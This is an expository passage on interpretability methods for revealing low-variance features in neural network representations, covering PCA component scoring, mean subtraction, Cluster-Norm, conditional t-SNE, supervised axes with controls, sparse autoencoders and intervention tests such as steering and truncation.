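Methods for finding a hidden feature differ in which labels they require. Scoring components against a feature, or choosing an axis to display it, requires labels for the hidden feature, so these methods only find features that someone already suspects. Holding a visible feature constant, subtracting it, and using conditional t-SNE require labels only for the features already visible in the plot, so these methods can reveal features nobody thought to look for.

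### Recolouring the plot and scoring later components

The easiest check is to colour the existing plot by each candidate feature in turn. This can reveal a feature that the plot contains but a reader has overlooked, such as the odd and even clumps in a crowded t-SNE plot. It doesn't help if the projection puts the two classes on top of each other.

With PCA, the next step is to look beyond the first two components. Six components make 15 pairs and 64 make 2,016, so scoring each component first is quicker than plotting every pair. A simple score is the fraction of a component's variance that the label explains. In the illustration with four easy features, the hard feature explains about 99% of the variance along PC 5 and almost none along the first four. Plotting PC 5 against any other component separates odd sums from even ones.

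Scores also help when a feature is split between components. In Chang's example with 15 variables, the group label explains roughly 40% of the variance along PC 1 and 50% along PC 15. A researcher with the labels would know to plot those two components against each other. Because components are uncorrelated, their scores add up to the fraction of the label's variance explained by a linear regression on all of them. A feature spread over many components can therefore have a high total score even if no single score is high.

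A feature can also score zero on every component and still be visible in a plot. Suppose two components each carry one binary digit and the feature is the XOR of the digits. Each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so the classes have the same mean on both components, but a plot coloured by class shows the pattern. The hard feature can't score zero on every component in the last hidden layer, because a flat boundary separates its classes there, but it may in earlier layers.

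Testing many features produces false hits. Twenty candidate features and 64 components give 1,280 scores, and about 13 of them will pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate even if the layer contains none of the features. It is safer to choose the component using half of the inputs and score it on the other half.

### Holding a known feature constant

If an easy feature dominates the plot, the researcher can make one plot of the inputs that have it and another of those that lack it. The feature then contributes no variance to either plot. In the illustration with two easy features, holding one of them constant moves the hard feature from PC 3 to PC 2.

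Holding known features constant quickly reduces the number of inputs left to plot. With four easy features, the researcher has to hold three constant to bring the hard feature into the first two components, which reduces 1,024 inputs to 128. Ten known features would leave about one input for each combination of values. Holding features constant also doesn't enlarge the clusters in a t-SNE plot, so the perplexity still has to stay below their size.

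A researcher who creates the inputs can avoid this loss by producing enough of them with the known feature fixed. Marks and Tegmark did much the same by using one template for all their statements about cities.

A separate plot for each value of the known feature is useful because the network may represent the hidden feature only when the known one is present. But if the two features nearly always occur together, the hidden one hardly varies within either plot and stays hard to see.

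### Subtracting the class means

Subtraction removes the known feature without discarding any inputs. The researcher averages the representations of all inputs with the feature and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the inputs without it. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so the principal components no longer reflect a difference between their means.

In the illustration with one easy feature, subtracting that feature removes 9 of the total variance of 10.64. The hard feature's variance of 1 is then 61% of the remaining 1.64, up from 9.4% of the total, and the hard feature moves to PC 1. With four easy features, the researcher can get the same result by predicting each representation from all four in a single regression and plotting the residuals.

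The improvement would be smaller in the trained network, which has far more unexplained variance than the illustration. The figures from Lampinen and colleagues imply that subtracting the easy feature would raise the hard feature's share of the variance from around 5% to about 10%. The hard feature would probably move from PC 3 to PC 2, and so appear in an ordinary two-dimensional plot, because the difference between the easy feature's class means can account for only one of the two components ahead of it.

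Subtraction also removes part of any hidden feature that is correlated with the known one. If the correlation between two yes-or-no features is r, a fraction 1 − r² of the hidden feature's variance remains. This is 75% when r is 0.5 but only 19% when r is 0.9.

Subtracting the class means does not remove interactions between features. Suppose that an otherwise irrelevant digit moves the representation 3 units one way or the other along some direction, and that the easy feature reverses which way. These movements average to zero both among inputs with the easy feature and among inputs without it, so subtracting the class means leaves them unchanged, with a variance of 9. PC 1 would then capture them, and the hard feature's share would return to 9.4%. The plot would split according to whether the digit matches the easy feature, rather than by either of the features the researcher has labels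 for.

Fixing the easy feature doesn't remove this variance either, but it makes the variance easier to identify, because each plot then splits by the digit alone. A researcher who knows both interacting features can remove the interaction by subtracting a separate mean for each combination of their values. This requires several inputs per combination, because a single input is its own mean and subtracting it leaves nothing.

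### Subtracting features nobody has labelled

A researcher who doesn't know which feature dominates the plot can use clustering to find the groups without labels. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) does this with pairs of texts like those of Burns and colleagues, one giving a positive answer and the other a negative one.

Cluster-Norm first averages the two representations in each pair and sorts these averages into clusters. An answer's correctness shifts the two representations in opposite directions, so it should cancel in the average and the clusters shouldn't form around it. Anything the two texts share, such as the same final word, remains. Within each cluster, it then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for the positive and negative texts. Finally, it takes the difference within each pair and applies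 PCA or another unsupervised method to these differences.

Subtracting each cluster's mean removes the distraction in the experiment where every prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Each difference in that experiment was the sum of ±δ for the review's sentiment and ±η for the word. In a cluster of only "Banana" pairs, η always has the same sign, so it is part of the cluster's mean. Subtracting the mean removes η and leaves ±δ.

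Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word and stated-opinion experiments with Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained on 70% of the pairs and tested on the rest. They normalised the test pairs only in the ordinary way, over the whole dataset, so the test did not use clusters. The table gives the accuracy on sentiment, and its last row is for a classifier trained with the correct labels.

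| Method | Random word | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| PC 1 | 51% | 68% |
| PC 1 with Cluster-Norm | 81% | 69% |
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77% | 77% |
| Supervised classifier | 94% | 85% |

Plots of the random-word data changed in the same way. PC 1 separated the reviews by word under ordinary normalisation and by sentiment after Cluster-Norm. But Cluster-Norm hardly improved the separation along PC 1 in the opinion experiment, even though it helped CCS. It also made almost no difference on a set of common true and false claims, where the researchers had added no distracting feature.

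The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. The researchers say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. If the assumption were false, the clusters could separate correct from incorrect answers, and normalisation would remove the feature it was meant to reveal.

Interactions between the word and sentiment can also remain after normalisation. Suppose the word changes how the model represents sentiment, so that the differences are ±(δ + κ) for "Banana" and ±(δ − κ) for "Shed". Both average to zero within their clusters, so normalisation leaves κ in place. If κ were longer than δ and at right angles to it, PC 1 would lie along κ and classify the reviews correctly for one word and backwards for the other. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove such terms, and cite evidence that language models represent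 XORs of many pairs of features along separate directions.

Cluster-Norm needs no label for the distracting feature, but it can only find a feature that differs between the two texts in a pair.

### Conditional t-SNE

t-SNE has no components to skip, so removing a known feature from a t-SNE plot means changing either the data or the objective. If the feature simply shifts the representation, changing the data is easier. In the illustration with four easy features, subtracting their effects from 1,024 inputs turns 32 clusters of 32 into two clusters of 512. A perplexity of 50 then fits easily inside each cluster, and the plot should show the hard feature clearly.

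Kang, García García and colleagues (2019) changed the t-SNE objective in *Conditional t-SNE*. They compared this with two methods that remove the known feature before running t-SNE, and found one difficult to tune and the other limited in the data it could handle.

Ordinary t-SNE matches the similarities on the page, qᵢⱼ, to the neighbour probabilities, pᵢⱼ. Conditional t-SNE matches adjusted similarities to the p's instead:

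rᵢⱼ = αqᵢⱼ / U if inputs i and j have the same known label
rᵢⱼ = βqᵢⱼ / U if their labels differ

Here α is greater than 1, β is between 0 and 1, and U makes the r's add up to 1. The researcher chooses β, which determines α. With two equally common labels and a β of 0.01, α is about 1.99, so a pair with the same label counts about 200 times as much as an equally distant pair with different labels. Points with the same label no longer have to be close in the plot to match a high p. Points with the same label repel each other more strongly, and points with different labels repel each other less. If α and β are both 1, the method is ordinary t-SNE.

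In one test, 1,000 artificial points formed five groups in their first four dimensions and four other groups in the next two. Ordinary t-SNE showed the five groups as large clusters. Conditional t-SNE, given those five groups as labels, showed the other four. When it was given labels for both sets of groups, it showed only noise.

They also plotted a model's representations of 500,000 Facebook users, based on the pages and groups each user followed. The ordinary plot grouped people mainly by region. After the researchers supplied region as a label, new clusters appeared, including one of users from different parts of the country who followed pages about horse riding. Nobody had to suspect an interest in horses beforehand, but someone still had to work out what the users in the cluster had in common.

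### Why conditional t-SNE can merge the wrong clusters

*Revised Conditional t-SNE* (Heiter, Kang and colleagues, 2023) shows that conditional t-SNE fails when the known feature already separates the data well. To save time, the program calculates attraction only between each input and its nearest neighbours, whose number is usually three times the perplexity. If the clusters are larger than that, all of an input's neighbours share its known label, so the program has no information about which inputs with a different label are closest. Weaker repulsion lets clusters with different labels overlap, but chance determines which ones do.

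The researchers demonstrated this with 1,500 points in two known groups, each divided into the same three hidden groups. At a perplexity of 30, the program kept 90 neighbours for each point, fewer than the average cluster size of at least 200 points. Conditional t-SNE made clusters from different hidden groups overlap.

The illustration with one easy feature has the same problem. Each of its four clusters contains 256 inputs, and at a perplexity of 50 each input has 150 neighbours, all from its own cluster. Conditional t-SNE could easily put odd sums that have the easy feature on top of even sums that lack it. The plot would then hide the hard feature, which ordinary t-SNE had shown.

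Keeping every pair of inputs doesn't solve this, because the probabilities for pairs with different labels are too small to affect the layout. Raising the perplexity increases these probabilities but loses local detail. In the artificial data, it produced two clusters instead of three.

The revised method finds equal numbers of neighbours with the same label and with different labels, and applies the weights to the p's instead of the q's. Neighbours with the same label now attract each other less, and those with different labels attract each other more. On the artificial data, the revised method recovered the three hidden groups.

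The results on real data were mixed. The researchers plotted 14,890 human pancreas cells measured with five technologies. They supplied the technology as the known label and hoped to see the 13 cell types. A score for how well the plot preserved neighbourhoods, adjusted for the known label, was 0.44 for ordinary t-SNE, 0.30 for the original conditional method and 0.24 for the revised one. However, the original conditional method also mixed more cells of different types.

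The original method worked better on these cells than on the artificial data because many neighbourhoods already contained more than one technology. For cells measured with one technology, an average of 68 out of 150 neighbours came from the others. For cells measured with another, only 10 did, and the original method placed those cells almost at random. The revised method is limited by its use of one β for every label, because a value small enough to merge distant groups can remove all information about neighbours with the same label.

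### Using distances as prior knowledge

Some known properties, such as the colours in an image, don't come as labels. Two images can differ slightly or greatly in colour, and dividing them into classes discards how much they differ. *Factoring Out Prior Knowledge from Low-Dimensional Embeddings* (Heiter, Fischer and Vreeken, 2021) introduced two methods, JEDI and CONFETTI, that accept a known distance between every pair of inputs.

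JEDI adds a second term to the t-SNE objective. The first term still rewards a plot in which points have the same neighbours as in the data, while the second rewards one in which their neighbours differ from those given by the known distances. The second term has an upper limit because the program could otherwise keep improving its score by departing further from the known distances, regardless of the data.

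CONFETTI changes the distances before any plotting method sees them. With both sets of distances scaled to a maximum of 1, the new distance between two different inputs is

D − λZ/2 + λ

where D is their distance in the data, Z is their known distance, and λ sets how much prior knowledge to remove. Inputs that are far apart in the known property therefore move closer together relative to the others. Adding λ keeps the results valid as distances, so the researcher can pass them to t-SNE, UMAP or any other method that works from distances.

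Both methods recovered four hidden clusters in artificial data where conditional t-SNE did not remove the known clusters satisfactorily. In a plot of 1,000 photographs of flowers, t-SNE arranged the flowers mainly by colour. When given the colour distances between the photographs, both methods mixed the colours and arranged the flowers by the number and shape of their petals.

For measurements of single cells from blood and spinal fluid, the known property was the activity of the genes that identify cell types. CONFETTI with UMAP separated the cells by batch and tissue in 10 minutes, while JEDI took 100 hours and showed no clear separation.

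Neither method required information about petals, batches or tissues. But both compare every pair of inputs, so 100,000 inputs would require about 5 billion distances. For neural networks, the known distance could be the difference in brightness between two images or in length between two texts.

### Choosing an axis with labels

When the researcher has labels for the hidden feature, the most direct way to show it is to make it an axis. The simplest choice is to plot each representation by its position along the feature's difference vector. The difference vector of an easy feature can serve as the other axis. In the illustration, this plot shows odd and even sums as two bands 2 units apart, no matter how many easy features the network computes. Both axes should have the same scale so that readers can see that the hard feature moves the representation only a third as far as the easy one.

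A linear probe can be a better choice than the difference vector when the noise is uneven, because it can give more weight to directions in which the points within each class vary little. The difference vector does not depend on that variation. In Chang's example, the two groups are about 2.7 standard deviations apart along their difference vector and almost ten along the best direction. Finding the best direction requires enough inputs to estimate the variation within the classes.

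Even the axis that reveals a nonlinear feature shows only part of how the network computes it. In the small network that computes XOR with the units "X or Y" and "X and Y", the difference vector separates the two classes but puts 00 and 11 at the same position. A researcher can see more of the solution by calculating the mean representation for each pattern of the relevant digits and applying PCA to those means.

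### Controls for supervised axes

An axis fitted to labels can produce two perfect clumps even if the labels are meaningless. Suppose there are 400 representations with 4,096 units each. A linear function has 4,096 adjustable weights and an adjustable constant, but it has to satisfy only 400 equations, one for each input's label. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), these equations have an exact solution for any labelling, so a linear classifier can always separate the points perfectly.

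The difference vector has the same weakness. Suppose the 400 representations are pure noise, with the same variance in every direction, and the researcher splits them at random into two halves. The two averages will differ slightly by chance in each of the 4,096 dimensions, and these differences add up. The halves will be about 6.4 standard deviations apart along the difference vector, which looks like an excellent separation.

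The first control is to fit the axis on some inputs and plot others. In the example with random halves, the gap then disappears. Near-copies of the same input should all be used for fitting or all be plotted, because an axis fitted to some of them can separate the rest without capturing the feature. When sentences are built from templates, it is better to hold out whole cities or topics than randomly chosen sentences.

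The second control is to shuffle the labels, fit a new axis, and score it on held-out inputs with shuffled labels. Repeating this about 100 times gives the range of scores expected by chance, and the real score should be well above that range. If the axes fitted to shuffled labels also score highly, something is wrong with the procedure.

These controls don't rule out a correlated feature. If most of the true statements in a dataset are short, an axis for truth may be an axis for length, and it will still separate new statements and do better than an axis fitted to shuffled labels. The researcher has to test it on inputs where the two features don't occur together, such as long true statements and short false ones.

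If labels are available only for an easier task, the researcher can fit the axis on that task and hope that it also works on the harder one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge answers to mathematical word problems. They compared it with methods that use no labels, including PCA on paired texts.

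The researchers made the task harder by adding distractions, such as a character who agreed with one of two solutions chosen at random. Every existing method they evaluated, including the probe with borrowed labels, did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones. In another test, each political statement had unrelated labels for accuracy and political stance. Most methods found the stance even when the prompt was about accuracy. A labelled axis is therefore more trustworthy when its labels come from the same kind of input as the plot.

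Even a well-tested axis shows only that the feature is present in the representation. Causal tests are needed to determine whether the network uses it.

### Equalising the variances

Since PCA hides features with little variance, it may seem sensible to give every direction the same variance. Whitening does this by dividing each input's score on every principal component by that component's standard deviation. (Rescaling individual units is a milder step, because correlated units can still combine to produce a large component.)

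But whitening also enlarges the noise. In the illustration with one easy feature, the easy feature, the hard feature and 62 directions of pure noise all end up with a variance of 1, so PCA can no longer rank one direction above another. The hard feature still separates cleanly along its own direction, but a researcher without labels cannot tell which of the 64 directions that is.

t-SNE suffers more. Before whitening, inputs that differ only in the hard feature have a squared distance 4 units larger than inputs that agree on both features, while chance variation in these distances has a standard deviation of only 0.23. After whitening, the difference is still about 4, but the chance variation has a standard deviation of about 22. An input's nearest neighbours are then almost as likely to have the other value of the hard feature as the same one.

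Whitening works even worse when there are fewer inputs than units. If a researcher whitens 400 representations with 4,096 units each and keeps every component with any variance, all 400 points end up exactly the same distance apart, so no plotting method based on those distances can recover any clusters.

Whitening only the first few components limits the noise, but the researcher must choose how many to keep, and a weak feature beyond the cutoff disappears. In the illustration with four easy features, keeping exactly five components would give all five features equal variance, but a two-dimensional plot still could not show them all clearly.

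### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for features without labelling any in advance. It learns a large set of directions, so it isn't limited to two dimensions. Researchers can then examine the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and try to work out what that direction represents.

But training an autoencoder also favours features with high variance, because it minimises the squared error of the rebuilt representation. In the illustration with four easy features, ignoring the hard feature would add an error of only 2.7% of the total variance. An autoencoder that may use only a few directions per input can reach a lower error by using them for stronger features.

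Removing a dominant component first reduces this problem. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on representations without PC 1, which massive activations dominated, and added PC 1 back afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside PC 1 by 33.9%, although much of that variance remained unexplained. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important features recurred in the affected models, compared with between 4% and 39.5% when PC 1 was left in.

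Delisle and Tan also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt, which found that whitening the representations made sparse autoencoders better at detecting concepts with a few features, but less accurate at reconstructing the representations. So whitening can help train an autoencoder even though it spoils a plot. Once an autoencoder has found a promising feature, the researcher can use that feature's values to colour the original plot and score the later components.

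## Testing whether a feature matters to the model's output

A feature may be visible in a plot, a classifier may be able to decode it from the representation, and the model's output may depend on it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

In the small networks, how easily a feature could be found in the last hidden layer did not always match how much it mattered to the output. Before training, a linear classifier could already decode the easy feature from that layer, but the output weights were still random, so the network could not yet output the feature's value. After training, one of the two outputs depended entirely on the hard feature, which the plot of the first two principal components did not show.

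An output can depend on information that no ordinary classifier can decode. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate step looks scrambled, but the decrypted answer is correct. This method is too slow for many practical uses, and the researchers suggest that the extra computation may push real networks towards simpler formats.

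*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes how work with probes between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. It warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from such findings. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the representation, which is called an intervention, and see whether the output changes too.

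### Pushing along the difference vector

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a feature matters to the output of a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. For every test input, they added or subtracted multiples of a feature's difference vector in the last hidden layer, then computed the network's outputs from the altered representations. Language model researchers use the same operation, called steering, to change what a model writes.

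A large enough push along either feature's vector reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input. Its answers about the other feature did not change, except when the push along the hard feature's vector was extremely large.

The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two classes are closer together. In the illustration, if the boundary lies halfway between the classes, a push of just over 1 unit reverses a typical answer about the hard feature, compared with just over 3 units for an easy one.

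The result is less surprising than it may seem, because the last hidden layer feeds directly into the outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the activations,

z = w·φ + b

and the network reports that the feature is present when z is positive. Adding a times the difference vector δ changes z by a(w·δ). The product w·δ is the average z when the feature is present minus the average z when it is absent. If the network is always right, this must be positive, so a large enough push is bound to reverse every answer. For the other feature's vector, the same product compares the average z between two groups of inputs that should hardly differ, because the features are independent.

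The network's accuracy therefore almost guarantees the result at this layer. Lampinen and colleagues present the experiment as a check on one network, and it confirms that the directions they measured are the ones the outputs depend on. The same intervention would be a more demanding test in an earlier layer, where nonlinear steps could cancel the change or spread its effect to other outputs.

### Keeping and dropping components

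A researcher can also test a PCA plot by keeping each representation's position along the plotted components, setting every other component to its average, and running the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right answer, the plotted components contain the information it needs for that output.

Lampinen and colleagues tested one of their networks by keeping only some components of its representations. With only the first two, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, the network lost the easy feature first.

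The formula for z shows why a component's variance is a poor guide to its effect on an output. If component i has direction vᵢ and variance λᵢ, it contributes a variance of

λᵢ(w·vᵢ)²

to z. PCA ranks components by λᵢ alone. In the illustration with two easy features, the first two components hold 92% of the variance, but w·vᵢ is zero on both of them for an output that reports only the hard feature. A network reduced to those components would have to guess.

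The four components needed in the truncation test don't quite match the plots, where the network with a single easy feature separated odd and even sums along PC 3, so three components should have been enough for that network. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It describes the network in the truncation test only as one of its multilayer perceptrons, so it may not be the network in the plot. The hard feature's position could also vary between training runs.

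Another possibility is that the output for the hard feature relies on PC 4 as well as PC 3. The network's threshold is fixed, so without PC 4 both groups could end up on the same side of it, even though a plot would still show them clearly separated along PC 3. Running the truncation test on the plotted network would show whether this happens.

### Reduced models on harder inputs

A reduced model can pass this test on familiar inputs and still fail on harder ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting at most ten deep. They scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

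The full models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with different bracket types. They were almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second of the two attention layers. In such a layer, the model compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each token so far, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. Each key and query had 32 dimensions. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the leading directions in a sample of 1,000 training strings, and projected every key and query onto them.

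With just four dimensions, the reduced models matched the full models' predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. Their predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the full models still handled almost perfectly. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster caused a similar gap.

Plots of the leading directions had suggested that the model finds each bracket's partner by working out how deeply the bracket is nested. People had already written an algorithm for transformers that solves the task this way, and the plots were broadly right about the method. But they made the model's representation of depth look less precise than it was. When a reduced model chose the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually off by an even number of levels. The leading directions clearly separated odd depths from even ones but separated individual depths less clearly.

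The easy distinction here is whether the depth is odd or even. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so this depends only on the token's position in the string, while the exact depth depends on all the brackets before it.

The researchers found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and found that the simplified models' predictions matched the full models' more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

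The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. When the researchers reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these words fell to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. They counted only the characters that the full model had predicted correctly. The head seemed to help the model copy earlier words, which requires attending to exactly the right place. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which a model can often predict from the surrounding characters. There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting.

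Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gaps. The leading directions were fitted to familiar data, so they may miss directions along which only unfamiliar inputs vary. If so, refitting them with harder examples included should help. Alternatively, the model may rely on features that account for little variance even when the sample includes the harder inputs. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation as a possible link to their own results, but neither paper tests the two against each other.

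A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues forced the attention layer to use only the single best match, the model did slightly better on deeply nested strings. In both cases, the simplified model's agreement with the full model on familiar inputs was a poor predictor of what the full model would do on new ones.

### Detecting and steering concepts

Language models allow a broader comparison between directions of high variance and directions chosen with labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Gemma 2, Google's language model. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it.

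Each method had to find a direction that could detect the concept in new texts. The researchers then added that direction to the model's representations while the model responded to unrelated instructions, and another language model judged the responses.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
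| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings of how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. A low rating on any of these lowers the whole score.

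The first principal component detected concepts better than chance, which Wu and colleagues call impressive for a method that learns without labels, but it did much worse than the difference vector. They calculated the component only from texts that expressed the concept. Those texts also differ in topic, style and much else, and any of these differences could account for more variance than the concept. Including texts without the concept made no significant difference. Massive activations may also have contributed, since they dominate the first component in the middle layer of the smaller Gemma model, but the benchmark did not test this.

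The probe's results show that good detection is not reliable evidence of an effect on the output. The probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference vector but was slightly worse than the principal component at steering. In the two sparse autoencoder rows, using labels to choose the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

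Suppose, for example, that a concept raises the activation of unit A by 1, while other content raises or lowers units A and B together by the same, much larger amount. Subtracting B from A cancels the other content and leaves only the concept, so a probe will learn to do this. But adding the probe's direction to a representation raises A and lowers B, whereas the concept only raises A. The model may therefore not treat the resulting representation as an instance of the concept.

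A low steering score doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each direction and kept the best, but a single vector added at one layer may be too crude to produce a fluent answer about the concept. The ranking of the methods is also disputed, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### What interventions can miss

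An intervention tests only the features that a researcher thinks of testing. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually find these features with PCA, regression or clustering, which tend to pick out features with high variance. A researcher could confirm that every feature in the plot affects the output and still miss the hard feature. In their 2025 discussion, they compare this to searching only under a streetlight, and add that the problem may be worse if the features that are easiest to detect are also the easiest to interpret.

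Strongly activating one feature can also hide another's contribution. Suppose an output switches on when its total input exceeds 1, an easy feature adds 4 to the total, and a hard feature adds 2. Either feature alone is enough to switch it on. If a researcher adds the easy feature to every input, the output always switches on, whether or not the hard feature is present, so the easy feature looks like the complete explanation. The hard feature's effect shows only in inputs that lack the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues call this problem preemption and credit the point to a 2024 paper by Aaron Mueller.

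Removing the easy feature would expose the effect in this example, because some inputs would still switch the output on. The researcher would then have to work out what those inputs have in common. A weaker push wouldn't necessarily help, since even a quarter of the easy feature's usual effect would bring an input to the threshold.

Interventions can also produce false positives. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a representation within a chosen subspace can alter the output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which creates the illusion that the subspace carries the feature. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to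 the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method for finding the subspace. The dispute concerns methods that search for a subspace, but it is a reason to check whether any intervention keeps the representation within the range that real inputs produce.

Lampinen and colleagues propose starting from the model's behaviour instead of its representations. In the basic network, a researcher who kept only the easy feature's direction would quickly find that one output worked perfectly and the other did no better than chance. Something else in the representation must therefore account for the second output, and the researcher could then search for it.

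Testing whether a feature matters to the output is much harder for a language model, which doesn't have a short list of outputs to check. The researchers recommend testing over a broad range of settings. The bracket experiments support this advice, because a check restricted to familiar patterns would have found almost nothing missing from the models with four dimensions.

### Later learning and the dispute over "bias"

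The variance that a feature explains can affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature, and trained new classifiers on their representations. The classifiers had to predict a new label. Both features predicted it equally well, and the researchers varied how reliably they did so. They then tested the classifiers on data in which the features were no longer correlated, to see which feature each classifier relied on.

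When both features were only weakly related to the label, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As the features became more reliable, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results. The hard feature was just as useful and equally available to a linear classifier, so accuracy does not explain why they relied more on the easy one.

A likely explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is the way such classifiers learn. In gradient descent, the weight along a feature's direction grows in proportion to the length of its difference vector. The feature's effect on the output is that weight multiplied by the same length, so the effect at first grows at a rate proportional to the length squared. By the figures for the basic network, the easy feature's effect would initially grow about ten times as fast as the hard feature's. If the easy feature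 is a reliable predictor, the classifier soon makes few errors and has little left to learn from the hard one. The best weights are small when both features are weak predictors, so the classifier has time to reach them for both.

This experiment bears on whether "bias" is the right word for the difference in variance between features. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection themselves in their 2025 discussion. The difference reflects real differences in how the network computes the features, and it has consequences. If the variance correctly indicates which features a later classifier will rely on, calling it a distortion seems odd.

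The easy features are also more robust to noise. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction to the representations in the illustration, and the boundaries are halfway between the classes, the network would misclassify the hard feature about 16% of the time and each easy feature only about 0.1% of the time. A plot in which the easy features dominate fairly reflects this difference.

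The researchers sympathize with the objection, but reply that people still draw skewed conclusions from the representations, whatever the cause is called. They give the example of a method that measures how differently a network represents each pair of inputs, then compares these measurements across networks. Under this method, two networks trained on the same hard features can appear less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy features. Someone who used it to judge which networks compute the same thing would get the wrong answer.

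Variance is useful evidence about which outputs noise will disrupt first and which features later training will favour, so the reply is convincing for that use of the data. The objection is convincing for other uses, because variance is poor evidence about which features the network computes. People most often read clusters in a plot as evidence of those features.
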